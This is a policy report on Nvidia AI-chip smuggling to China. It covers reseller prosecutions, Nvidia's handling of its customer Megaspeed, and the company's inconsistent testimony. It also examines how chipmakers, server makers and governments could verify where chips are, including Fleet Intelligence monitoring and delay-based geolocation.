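Janford, ALX, Hao Global and EarthMade were all resellers, and in each case the people running the business have been accused by prosecutors or have pleaded guilty. Requiring resellers to identify their customers would not have helped, because these resellers allegedly knew who their customers were. Such a rule might still help honest resellers detect customers who lie to them, but when the reseller is dishonest, its supplier has to do the checking.

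Server makers often had warning signs they could have noticed. In the ALX case, the named buyer did not exist at its address, which a visit or a search of local business records might have revealed. A property company ordering AI accelerators closely resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. Hao Global ordered more than 7,000 chips, which would have needed about nine megawatts of power once installed in servers, so Lenovo could have asked which building would house them. Lenovo's statement about falsified assurances suggests that it may have asked and received a false answer.

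Sales inside the United States are a particular weakness. When Lenovo sold to a buyer in Texas, the sale was domestic, and the smuggler became the exporter. BIS's new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours does not affect that first sale.

Nvidia probably could not have caught most of the reseller schemes from its own records. Two hundred chips, or even 7,000, are hard to notice among the millions it sells to server makers. The Supermicro scheme was much larger. Its 80,000 chips would fill about 10,000 servers, which need at least 100 megawatts to run. That is ten times the level at which BIS now advises extra scrutiny of a data centre. Few companies in Southeast Asia could have used that much equipment, so Nvidia would have had good reason to ask where it was.

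Whether asking would have helped depends on who answered, since a question to Supermicro's sales side might have reached Liaw or Chang. If Nvidia had insisted on seeing the machines running, Company-1 would have needed a working data centre, which is much harder to fake than a warehouse full of boxes. The best argument in the criminal record for making the chipmaker check as well as the server maker is that the chipmaker's staff do not report to the server maker's executives. But Nvidia would have needed customer names that Supermicro had no legal duty to hand over, and BIS published its advice on data-centre power only in May 2025, when the $510 million of servers was already being moved.

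In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, US customs officials had little reason to stop the shipments. The paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when the goods left, and exports to those countries did not then need a licence. Since November 2026, the same shipment, if declared honestly, would go before BIS. A smuggler who relabels the chips as something else could still get them past customs unless an officer opens the box.

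It may be better to inspect shipments at the last border before China, where sending the contents on is illegal whatever the earlier documents said. In the Supermicro case, customs officers in Southeast Asia would do this, but they enforce their own countries' laws and may have no reason to stop goods for the US government.

Checks after delivery seldom recover chips, but they can stop the next order if they happen soon enough. The officer who could not find ALX's customer and the inspectors who visited Company-1 were looking for servers that had allegedly already gone. Supermicro's audit took place about three months after the $510 million of servers moved, and the Commerce Department's inspection about seven months after. Company-1 had been placing large orders since 2024. Inspecting the first few hundred machines while they were running, before shipping more, would have put far less hardware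 at risk.

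## Megaspeed: what Nvidia knew about one large customer

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys AI servers, installs them in rented data-centre space in Malaysia and elsewhere, and sells the computing power. It used to be 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and it quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. It reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $4.6 billion, from 2023 onwards. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records of at least $4.8 billion in purchases between June 2024 and February 2026.

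Megaspeed got at least some of its hardware through server makers. Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro board member got around the company's compliance hold on Megaspeed. But Nvidia knew Megaspeed much better than it knows most of its customers' customers. Nvidia vetted Megaspeed, sent inspectors to its sites and gave officials records about it, and Nvidia's chief executive met Megaspeed's management.

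Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Authorities had not charged it by 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). The indictment that prosecutors unsealed the next day charges only individuals.

### A new customer with no revenue

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026 about the company's original review of Megaspeed. A committee aide pointed out that when Megaspeed applied to become a customer about three years earlier, it reported no revenue and an apparent shell company had taken ownership of it only days before. Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

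Megaspeed's lack of revenue is the easier point for Nvidia to defend. A company that rents out AI chips has nothing to rent out until it has bought some, so many honest start-ups would also have no revenue at first. BIS also did not publish its list of red flags for AI chips until May 2025.

The change of owner is harder to dismiss. If a Chinese parent still controlled the shell company, Megaspeed's purchases from November 2023 onwards needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. A reviewer therefore needed to know who owned the buyer to tell whether the sale was lawful.

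When the *New York Times* later reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies, Nvidia publicly denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed's alleged Chinese ownership and the alleged smuggling, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*.

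### When did Nvidia stop selling?

Teter testified that a US authority, which he did not name, asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in late 2024. Nvidia also knew that the Commerce Department was checking whether shipments to Megaspeed had arrived.

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. She is the former executive with whom Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship, and the two are not otherwise related.

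Nvidia and its executives have given differing accounts of when and why the company cut off Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises what the company told Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports Huang's account to the Senate, and *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports Teter's account.

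| Who gave the account | When Nvidia stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Bloomberg, November 2025 | No stop mentioned | It had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the answer was no |
| Teter to a White House official, about August 2026 | No date reported | Bad publicity around Alice Huang |
| An Nvidia spokesman to the *Wall Street Journal*, November 2026 | June 2025 | None reported |
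| Teter to the House, 2 December 2026 | October 2025 | Megaspeed refused access to a site in Malaysia |
| Huang to the Senate, 3 December 2026 | June 2025 | Megaspeed resisted inspections |

There may have been two stops, a partial one in June and a full one in October, and Teter did not rule that out. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), he could not recall a June block and said he was "only sure that we did it in October". But he also testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". If he is right, the joint statement does not independently confirm what Nvidia's spokesman says.

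Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in November 2025 is hard to reconcile with either date. A company that had already cut off a suspicious customer would normally say so when a reporter asked about that customer. Nvidia instead answered that the government had not required it to cut off Megaspeed.

Teter and Huang also disagree about when Huang learned of the October block. Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the block. A day earlier, Huang had told the leaders of the same committees that he learned of it "quite a bit later", and that he could not confirm when or why Nvidia had stopped selling. He added that Megaspeed was by then a small customer.

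### The chips that arrived in November

According to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is about 244 full racks of 72 chips each. The chips arrived five months after one of the reported stop dates and one month after the other.

The first GB300 systems reached customers only in July 2025, so the chips in this shipment probably left Nvidia after June. If Nvidia did block Megaspeed in June, either the block did not cover sales through server makers or somebody got around it. An October block fits the shipment better, because a server maker could have bought the chips in August, built the racks and shipped them before it heard about the block.

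The server makers may also never have heard about the block, in which case it would have stopped very little. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have passed a sales block on to them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). But this summary, written by the committee's Republican majority, mentions the point directly after a wider block on companies associated with Alice Huang, so Teter may have been talking about that one.

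Nvidia's spokesman said that the June ban covered "all sales and shipments" and that Commerce had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. Spare parts cannot plausibly account for 17,544 new chips. In November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia gives to companies that rent out its hardware.

### What the inspections could and could not find

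Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, more than a third of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought. Bloomberg had earlier reported a similar gap, of tens of thousands of chips, between the number Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres.

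These two gaps may have the same cause if Nvidia's inspectors worked from the incomplete sales count. An inspector with a list of 86,000 chips who finds 86,000 chips will report that nothing is missing. Nvidia could therefore have been honest when it told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

Innocent explanations could account for part of the shortfall. If Nvidia made its count before November, the GB300 shipment alone would explain about a third of the gap. A server can also appear twice in trade records, for instance if it enters a country, leaves for repair and returns. Neither explanation seems likely to cover all 50,000.

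In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Storing so many chips would be odd for a cloud company, which earns nothing from servers it has not installed. New data centres are often late, so a few months in storage would be unremarkable. But 136,000 chips would need at least 170 megawatts of power, based on the consumption of an H200 server, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity could explain. Nvidia knows how much power its products use and could have done this calculation whenever Megaspeed placed a large order.

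Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators during its inspections, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. This is the most damaging report about the inspections, and Nvidia declined to comment. The operators might have been describing a later date, or the machines might have been there under the name of a subsidiary such as Speedmatrix, which Nvidia also blocked. The operators might also have denied having the hardware to distance themselves from a notorious tenant. If none of these explanations is true, Nvidia gave the government an inaccurate account of its own inspections.

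Teter conceded under oath that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale diversion, or diversion after the visit. According to the committee's summary, he also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. That tolerance is defensible, since 50 chips would not fill one rack and any large inventory has errors, but a shortfall of 50,000 is a thousand times larger.

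His account of October is harder to reconcile with the company's assurance. Nvidia's team went to a Malaysian site but could not open the crates, because Megaspeed said the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Teter ordered the block for that reason. About a month later, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was in place. Either the inspectors got access in the meantime, or the company vouched for hardware it had been unable to inspect.

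### The government's part

Teter first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when an Nvidia executive told him of a meeting about Singapore's investigation into her. Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives had attended. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer and to Alice Huang, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about what he called Nvidia's "strange issue". Kessler referred him to the enforcement officials on the case, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

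In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. Within weeks of Teter's call to Kessler, the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, a political appointee, according to YAC News's summary of reporting by Bloomberg and others. They were also ordered, separately, not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the first instruction. A Commerce official said that Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said that Teter had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment.

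The investigation then halted. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), which reproduces a *New York Times* headline, says the halt came after Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says the Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause. These accounts can both be true. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside when they open a criminal case, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Nothing public shows that Teter's call caused the instruction to the agents, or that the instruction made them lose any evidence. Senators are likely to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the halt when he testifies to the Senate Banking Committee, which is due to happen on 17 December.

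It is unclear how far Nvidia can rely on the government's "no". Nobody has said publicly which official gave that answer, when, or what Nvidia had told them first. Officials who would not discuss the investigation with Teter were unlikely to warn him against doing business with a suspect, and they might have preferred that Megaspeed not notice a change. The answer may also have meant only that no rule yet required Nvidia to stop, not that officials advised it to continue. According to Teter, Nvidia did not tell the government about the October block.

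Still, Washington had a simple way to end the sales much sooner, which was to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, BIS's list of companies to which exports need a licence. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that Commerce did so only in November 2026. That was 17 months after BIS agents had visited the company in person. American companies now need a licence to sell their technology to Megaspeed, according to *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026).

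Singapore's inquiry was also inconclusive. Police and customs there began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. A year later the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they issued her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

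### Deceived, or careful not to know?

On one reading, Megaspeed deceived Nvidia, or at least withheld enough that a reasonable seller could not have known. Nvidia reviewed the customer, gave officials records when they asked and sent people to count the hardware. When Megaspeed would not let them open crates, Teter stopped the sales. Police have powers that no chipmaker has, yet they could not establish an offence by Alice Huang, and she gave them false information. Teter said he still does not know of any diversion by Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed it was happening. If Megaspeed's chips turn out to be in Malaysian data centres, there may have been no smuggling.

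The other reading is that Nvidia avoided knowing, which the law can treat as knowledge. In a November 2026 letter, 15 experts asked for an inquiry into that possibility. Nvidia had questions about Megaspeed's ownership to look into in 2023, and it received an official request for records in 2024 and a much broader one in May 2025. Teter still testified that no one had raised a concern about diversion. He may have meant that no colleague had, but when export-control investigators request records about one named customer, it is hard to see the request as anything but such a concern. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked Teter whether it surprised him that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than Nvidia did. Reporters had found the GB300 shipment in trade records, which Nvidia could also have searched.

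Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang makes this reading more plausible but does not prove it. He told the House that nobody at Nvidia knew about it, so it could not have affected whether staff kept him informed. But staff could still notice that the chief executive was attending meetings about a customer's legal troubles, and that alone might discourage a compliance officer from pressing hard. When the committees asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he said that one "must consider the possibility". In *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), a House Select Committee on China statement published with the transcript, the two chairmen questioned whether Nvidia had "maintained basic export control compliance systems".

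Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony gave the impression that nobody at Nvidia was in charge of export controls. Huang said that Teter had "ultimate control" of compliance, while Teter called it a "team and companywide effort". Meeks's criticism suggests a less sinister explanation than wilful blindness or a clever deception. The sales staff may have known about the orders, the inspectors about the crates and the lawyers about the records requests, without anyone putting these facts together. This would be a serious failure, but carelessness does not count as knowledge under the EAR.

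Up to the summer of 2025, the public evidence is about as consistent with carelessness as with anything worse. Nvidia's conduct after October is harder to excuse, because its general counsel, Teter, had decided that Megaspeed's behaviour justified a block. Teter accepts that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows that the server maker will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips. He and Nvidia's critics therefore disagree much more about what Nvidia knew than about its obligations.

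### The records that would decide it

Nvidia's order system should show when it blocked Megaspeed, and its correspondence should show whether it told the server makers. An email in June or October 2025 telling them not to supply Megaspeed would be strong evidence of good faith and shift attention to whoever shipped the GB300s. If Nvidia knew that server makers were still filling Megaspeed's orders and chose not to tell them about the block, the case for wilful blindness would be much stronger.

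The cause of the 50,000-chip error matters in a similar way. Server makers may have sent Nvidia incomplete figures, in which case somebody misled it. If Nvidia had the full figures and gave officials a smaller number, that would be much more serious than failing to ask questions. The inspectors' reports would show which serial numbers the inspectors looked for, which eight operators they visited and what they told Teter before Nvidia reassured Bloomberg.

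Investigators would also want the 2023 customer file. It might contain either a possibly forged document naming a legitimate owner outside China or a reviewer's unanswered question about the shell company. A note of the conversation in which the government said "no" would also help, especially if it recorded what Nvidia had disclosed about its failed inspection.

Whether any chips went to China is a separate question. Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had cooperated with US authorities and had hired an American law firm to carry out a full census of its chips. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, outsiders will have reason to doubt a total alone. A list of serial numbers would be more convincing, because Nvidia and the server makers could compare it with what they sold, and BIS could pick machines from the list and check in person that they are running.

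## What a chipmaker can observe after a chip is sold

Nvidia tried to account for Megaspeed's chips by counting its partners' sales and sending people to check data centres, but both methods are slow. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Nvidia said it could not track products after selling them, but the company already had ordinary business records to draw on. It could also have identified running chips more quickly by querying them remotely, since AI accelerators spend most of their working lives connected to a network.

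### The records a maker accumulates

Nvidia does not appear to have published a list of what it keeps on chips it has sold. A company in its position would ordinarily have access to these records:

| Record | Name it usually contains | Does it reach the end user? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number at first sale | The server maker, distributor or direct buyer | Only in a direct sale |
| Partners' sales reports | The partner's customer | If the partner knows the end user and reports it truthfully |
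| Warranty and repair requests | The server maker | Only where Nvidia supports the owner directly |
| Software licences | The organisation that registers | Often, but many owners can do without a licence |
| Driver downloads | None, only an internet address | No |
| Support calls | The caller | If the owner calls Nvidia and gives its real name |

Serial numbers mainly help after someone has found a diverted chip. If a server turns up in Shenzhen, Nvidia can tell investigators which server maker bought its chips, and the server maker can look up its own customer. But Nvidia's records don't change when the server crosses a border. A printed number is also easy to copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts that the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers.

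Sales reports are the best of these records for identifying a user before anything goes wrong. Nvidia should find it easy to collect them from its few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but these distributors sell mostly to a much larger number of small resellers, who would have to pass on the user's name. Nvidia did get such information from partners when it counted Megaspeed's purchases, though the 50,000-chip error in that count shows that the information can be very incomplete. A sales report would also have listed the sham buyer in the Supermicro case as a genuine end user.

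A lack of repair requests could be a sign that chips have been diverted. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the 800 chips in the hypothetical Malaysian order would need three or four replacements a year, and if failures are independent, there is about a 3% chance that none would fail. A customer with 50,000 chips should need about 225 replacements a year. If it asked for none, its chips would probably be in storage or in the hands of someone who could not ask. But the owner of a Dell server normally calls Dell, so Nvidia would need the server makers' repair records to notice the missing requests. The method also doesn't work for a buyer with only one or two servers.

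Software gives a chipmaker weaker evidence of who has its chips. Anyone can download a driver, the basic program that lets a computer use the chip, and a download from a Chinese address is little evidence of diversion because Chinese buyers have bought many Nvidia chips lawfully. Paid licences are more useful because they require a customer account. In October 2026 Huang said he wanted software fees of about $2,000 per chip each year, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's AI chips already make billions*. If most owners paid, Nvidia would have a yearly record of who was using its chips, and a large buyer that never paid would stand out.

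### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced in late 2025 that it was developing an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring data-centre chips. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of readings on temperature, power use, errors and how busy each chip is, along with an inventory of the hardware and software. The service is free. The agent cannot change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

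Most of this is maintenance data, and Nvidia markets the service for maintenance. The most useful feature for catching diversion is attestation, which checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software. The chip signs a set of measurements with its own unique cryptographic key, and an Nvidia server verifies the signature daily or on demand. A dummy with a copied sticker would fail this check, and so would a different chip substituted for the missing one.

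Nvidia's documents are much vaguer about location. Press accounts based on a Reuters report, such as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, describe software that works out which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says the software is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up where an internet address is registered.

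But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, version 1.1, describes no such estimate. It describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. The customer assigns each machine to a zone by hand, so a smuggler could put a server in Shanghai into a zone named after a Malaysian city. Nvidia's servers should at least receive the internet address from which the agent connects, though a smuggler could disguise it by routing the traffic through another country. Nvidia may be running the delay check itself without showing customers the result, or it may not have released the check yet.

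The software supports three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell, and the newer Vera Rubin. Attestation works only on the last two. This is a serious gap, because the chips in the Hao Global and ALX cases were Hoppers, and the A100s in the Florida case are older and not supported at all. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the company was examining options for the earlier generations. Hopper hardware may be adequate, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already contain a secure area that could support location checks, and Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

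Fleet Intelligence was entirely voluntary until late 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US whose main business is renting out AI chips.

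The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or, apparently, any buyer that says it wants the servers for its own use, as the sham buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen if a customer installed the agent and later switched it off.

By the end of November, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Even if all were B200s, they would provide less than 2% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits", and Huang presented it to the Senate as an anti-smuggling tool. Neither the announcement nor his written testimony mentions any diversion detected with the software.

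### Locating a chip by its response time

A delay-based check doesn't depend on what the owner says. A landmark, which is a server whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and the signature identifies the chip.

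Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

distance = ½ × response time × 200 km per millisecond.

A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km of the landmark server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. The time the chip spends signing its reply also adds delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

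Suppose a reseller declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur but installs it in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away. The verifier has landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. The fastest replies that fibre allows are roughly these:

| Landmark | If the chip is in Kuala Lumpur | If the chip is in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Under 1 millisecond | 37.5 milliseconds |
| Hong Kong | 25 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |

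If the verifier requires a reply to reach the Kuala Lumpur landmark within 5 milliseconds, the chip in Shanghai fails. Its owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows.

The owner may still be able to hide the chip's location by delaying its replies. If the chip answered a test from Hong Kong in 15 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,500 km of Hong Kong, which rules out Malaysia. Adding another 15 milliseconds would make the reply consistent with Kuala Lumpur, but the chip would still fail a test run from Kuala Lumpur.

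A chip that hasn't been diverted can also fail a location check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and network congestion among the causes of misleading delays. A chip in a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which would place it within 4,000 km of the verifier, a range that includes Shanghai. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate further. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and part of Indonesia are also within 500 km of Kuala Lumpur.

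Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader could shorten response times by using private fibre and high-speed links. If a verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds when it converts delay into distance, a chip with an unusually direct connection would look closer than it is. The 200 km limit already assumes perfect fibre, so faster links of this kind would not defeat it. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but would still need 25 milliseconds for the round trip to Shanghai.

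A more promising way to cheat would be to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which could then answer immediately. Forwarding the random number to Shanghai would not help, because the computer would have to wait for the signed reply. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel treat key extraction as a real possibility when someone has physical possession of the chip. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

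### How accurate the tests have been

Alpay and Alpay (2026) give the most detailed published error figures in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented machines with Nvidia chips, measured network delays, and checked whether the delays were consistent with the declared site and with 11 false locations around the world.

| Machine tested | Landmarks that gave usable results | Result | False locations rejected |
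|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of the nearest landmark | 9 of 11 |
| V100, a chip from 2017 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

The Sofia test was the weakest because the rented machine measured its own delays to distant public servers. One of the two false locations the test failed to reject was in effect the true one, because Alpay and Alpay's list of 11 candidates includes Sofia itself.

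The other was Reykjavik. For the B200, measuring devices around the world timed replies from the machine. The reply to the nearest device took 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km from it. The estimate for the V100 was less precise because its area had fewer such devices.

An error of 270 km is small enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hanoi from the Chinese side of the border. All three machines were cooperating, however, so the figures show how well the method works on honest owners. Alpay and Alpay say their hardware fingerprint would stop a smuggler from using a stand-in machine. This seems too optimistic, because their timing test measures how quickly the host computer answers, and reading the chip's fingerprint takes far longer than a round trip to Shanghai. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer the timing test itself and fetch the fingerprint from China. A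 signed reply from the chip, timed as a single exchange, would be harder to fake.

The cost is trivial for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the cost of a network of several dozen landmarks at less than $1 million over several years. Both cite the same researchers, Brass and Aarne, so at least one summary probably leaves something out. Even the highest figure is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025.

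### Chips that do not answer

A location check works only on a chip that is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot detect a chip during shipping or storage, which is when the servers in most of the criminal cases were allegedly diverted. Once a smuggled server is in China, its new owner can keep it off the internet or block its traffic to Nvidia. Some honest owners also isolate their machines, for example to protect government or medical data, so a missing signal is by itself weak evidence of diversion.

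A chip's failure to report is more informative if the customer has promised to keep it connected. If Nvidia had required this of Megaspeed, it could have seen on the dashboard that tens of thousands of chips were unaccounted for, without relying on a partner's sales count, and asked about them before the next order. Tim Fist told Reuters that location checks would let BIS separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that "warrant further investigation". BIS has few inspectors, and it could choose their visits much better with fewer than a hundred thousand doubtful chips to consider instead of millions.

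Older chips will be a problem for years. Nvidia can add features to some of them through software updates, but the owner has to install the update, and a smuggler has good reason not to. Checks that Nvidia builds into newly sold chips would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates had already reached China by the end of 2025.

Customers may also refuse to use the software. Foreign governments and companies could reasonably dislike having their data centres report to an American company that answers to American officials, and Nvidia must also consider Chinese regulators' suspicions about back doors. But customers have had more reason to accept it since BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia and its neighbours. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server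 seller International Computer Concepts, as saying that if promising to use the software helped his customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

### What "cannot track" leaves out

Nvidia cannot locate a chip that stays switched off, and no data from a chip can show that its owner plans to resell it. Location checks also cannot identify who is renting a correctly installed chip. These limits affect a large part of the diversion problem.

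Nvidia already knows the first buyer of each chip. It also receives data from the machines whose chips are in Fleet Intelligence, and the service keeps that data for a year by default. Nvidia could learn roughly where most of its newer chips in running data centres are by making regular check-ins a condition of sale, though the main drawback would be lost customers. It could also learn more about its partners' customers by asking for their names and comparing them with repair and licence records.

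Collecting this data would also change Nvidia's legal position. If a server that a customer declared in Malaysia began connecting from a Chinese address, Nvidia's own records would contain a red flag, which would be harder to ignore if the server also failed a delay check for weeks. The current knowledge standard therefore gives a cautious chipmaker a reason to keep the checks optional.

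## What server makers, resellers and governments can check

Most of the servers in the criminal cases allegedly went missing before anyone switched them on, too early for Nvidia's remote checks to detect. By then a server maker or reseller had taken payment, delivered the machines and learned details of the order that Nvidia doesn't see. Governments usually know less than the seller about a particular sale, but they can search warehouses and make banks hand over records.

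### What the sellers know

A server maker knows the delivery address, and for the largest systems it may also know the building where they are installed. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 GB300s needs plumbing and a large power supply, and the manufacturer's engineers or a contractor usually start it up. An eight-chip H200 server is much easier to install, so a buyer can plausibly say that its own staff will do the work, which gives smugglers a reason to prefer the smaller machines.

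The seller can also see who pays, but usually not where the buyer got the money. Dennis (2026), in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, reports that the people behind Janford Realtor collected $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Whoever sold Janford its chips would have seen payments from a company in Tampa. EarthMade and its bank could see the $176 million that allegedly came from two Malaysian shipping companies, but EarthMade's supplier probably could not. A supplier can ask a reseller where its money comes from, but a dishonest reseller can give a false answer.

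Sellers' checks have stopped large orders. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, one of the three people accused of inventing buyers in Thailand, allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million. About 600 of them held chips that needed an export licence for China. Gerut reports that an unnamed company's compliance controls blocked the purchase. The group then allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

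As the second attempt suggests, a broker turned away by one server maker can go to a competitor that may not know about the refusal. Nvidia supplies all the big server makers, so it is well placed to collect reports of refused orders and warn the others. Whether its partners must send such reports depends on their contracts, most of which are confidential. Distributors' ordinary sales reports would not cover refused orders. Nvidia told Gerut that its partners must be committed to "strict compliance", which might not include a duty to report suspicious buyers.

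### Why a seller might not refuse

Suppose a server maker would earn 10%, or $3 million, on the hypothetical $30 million order for 100 servers. If it ships the servers and they go to China, BIS could fine it up to $60 million. On financial grounds alone, it should refuse the order if the chance of paying that fine exceeds 5%. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, but a seller is fined only if officials also decide to pursue it, and no server maker is known to be a defendant in any of the eight criminal cases.

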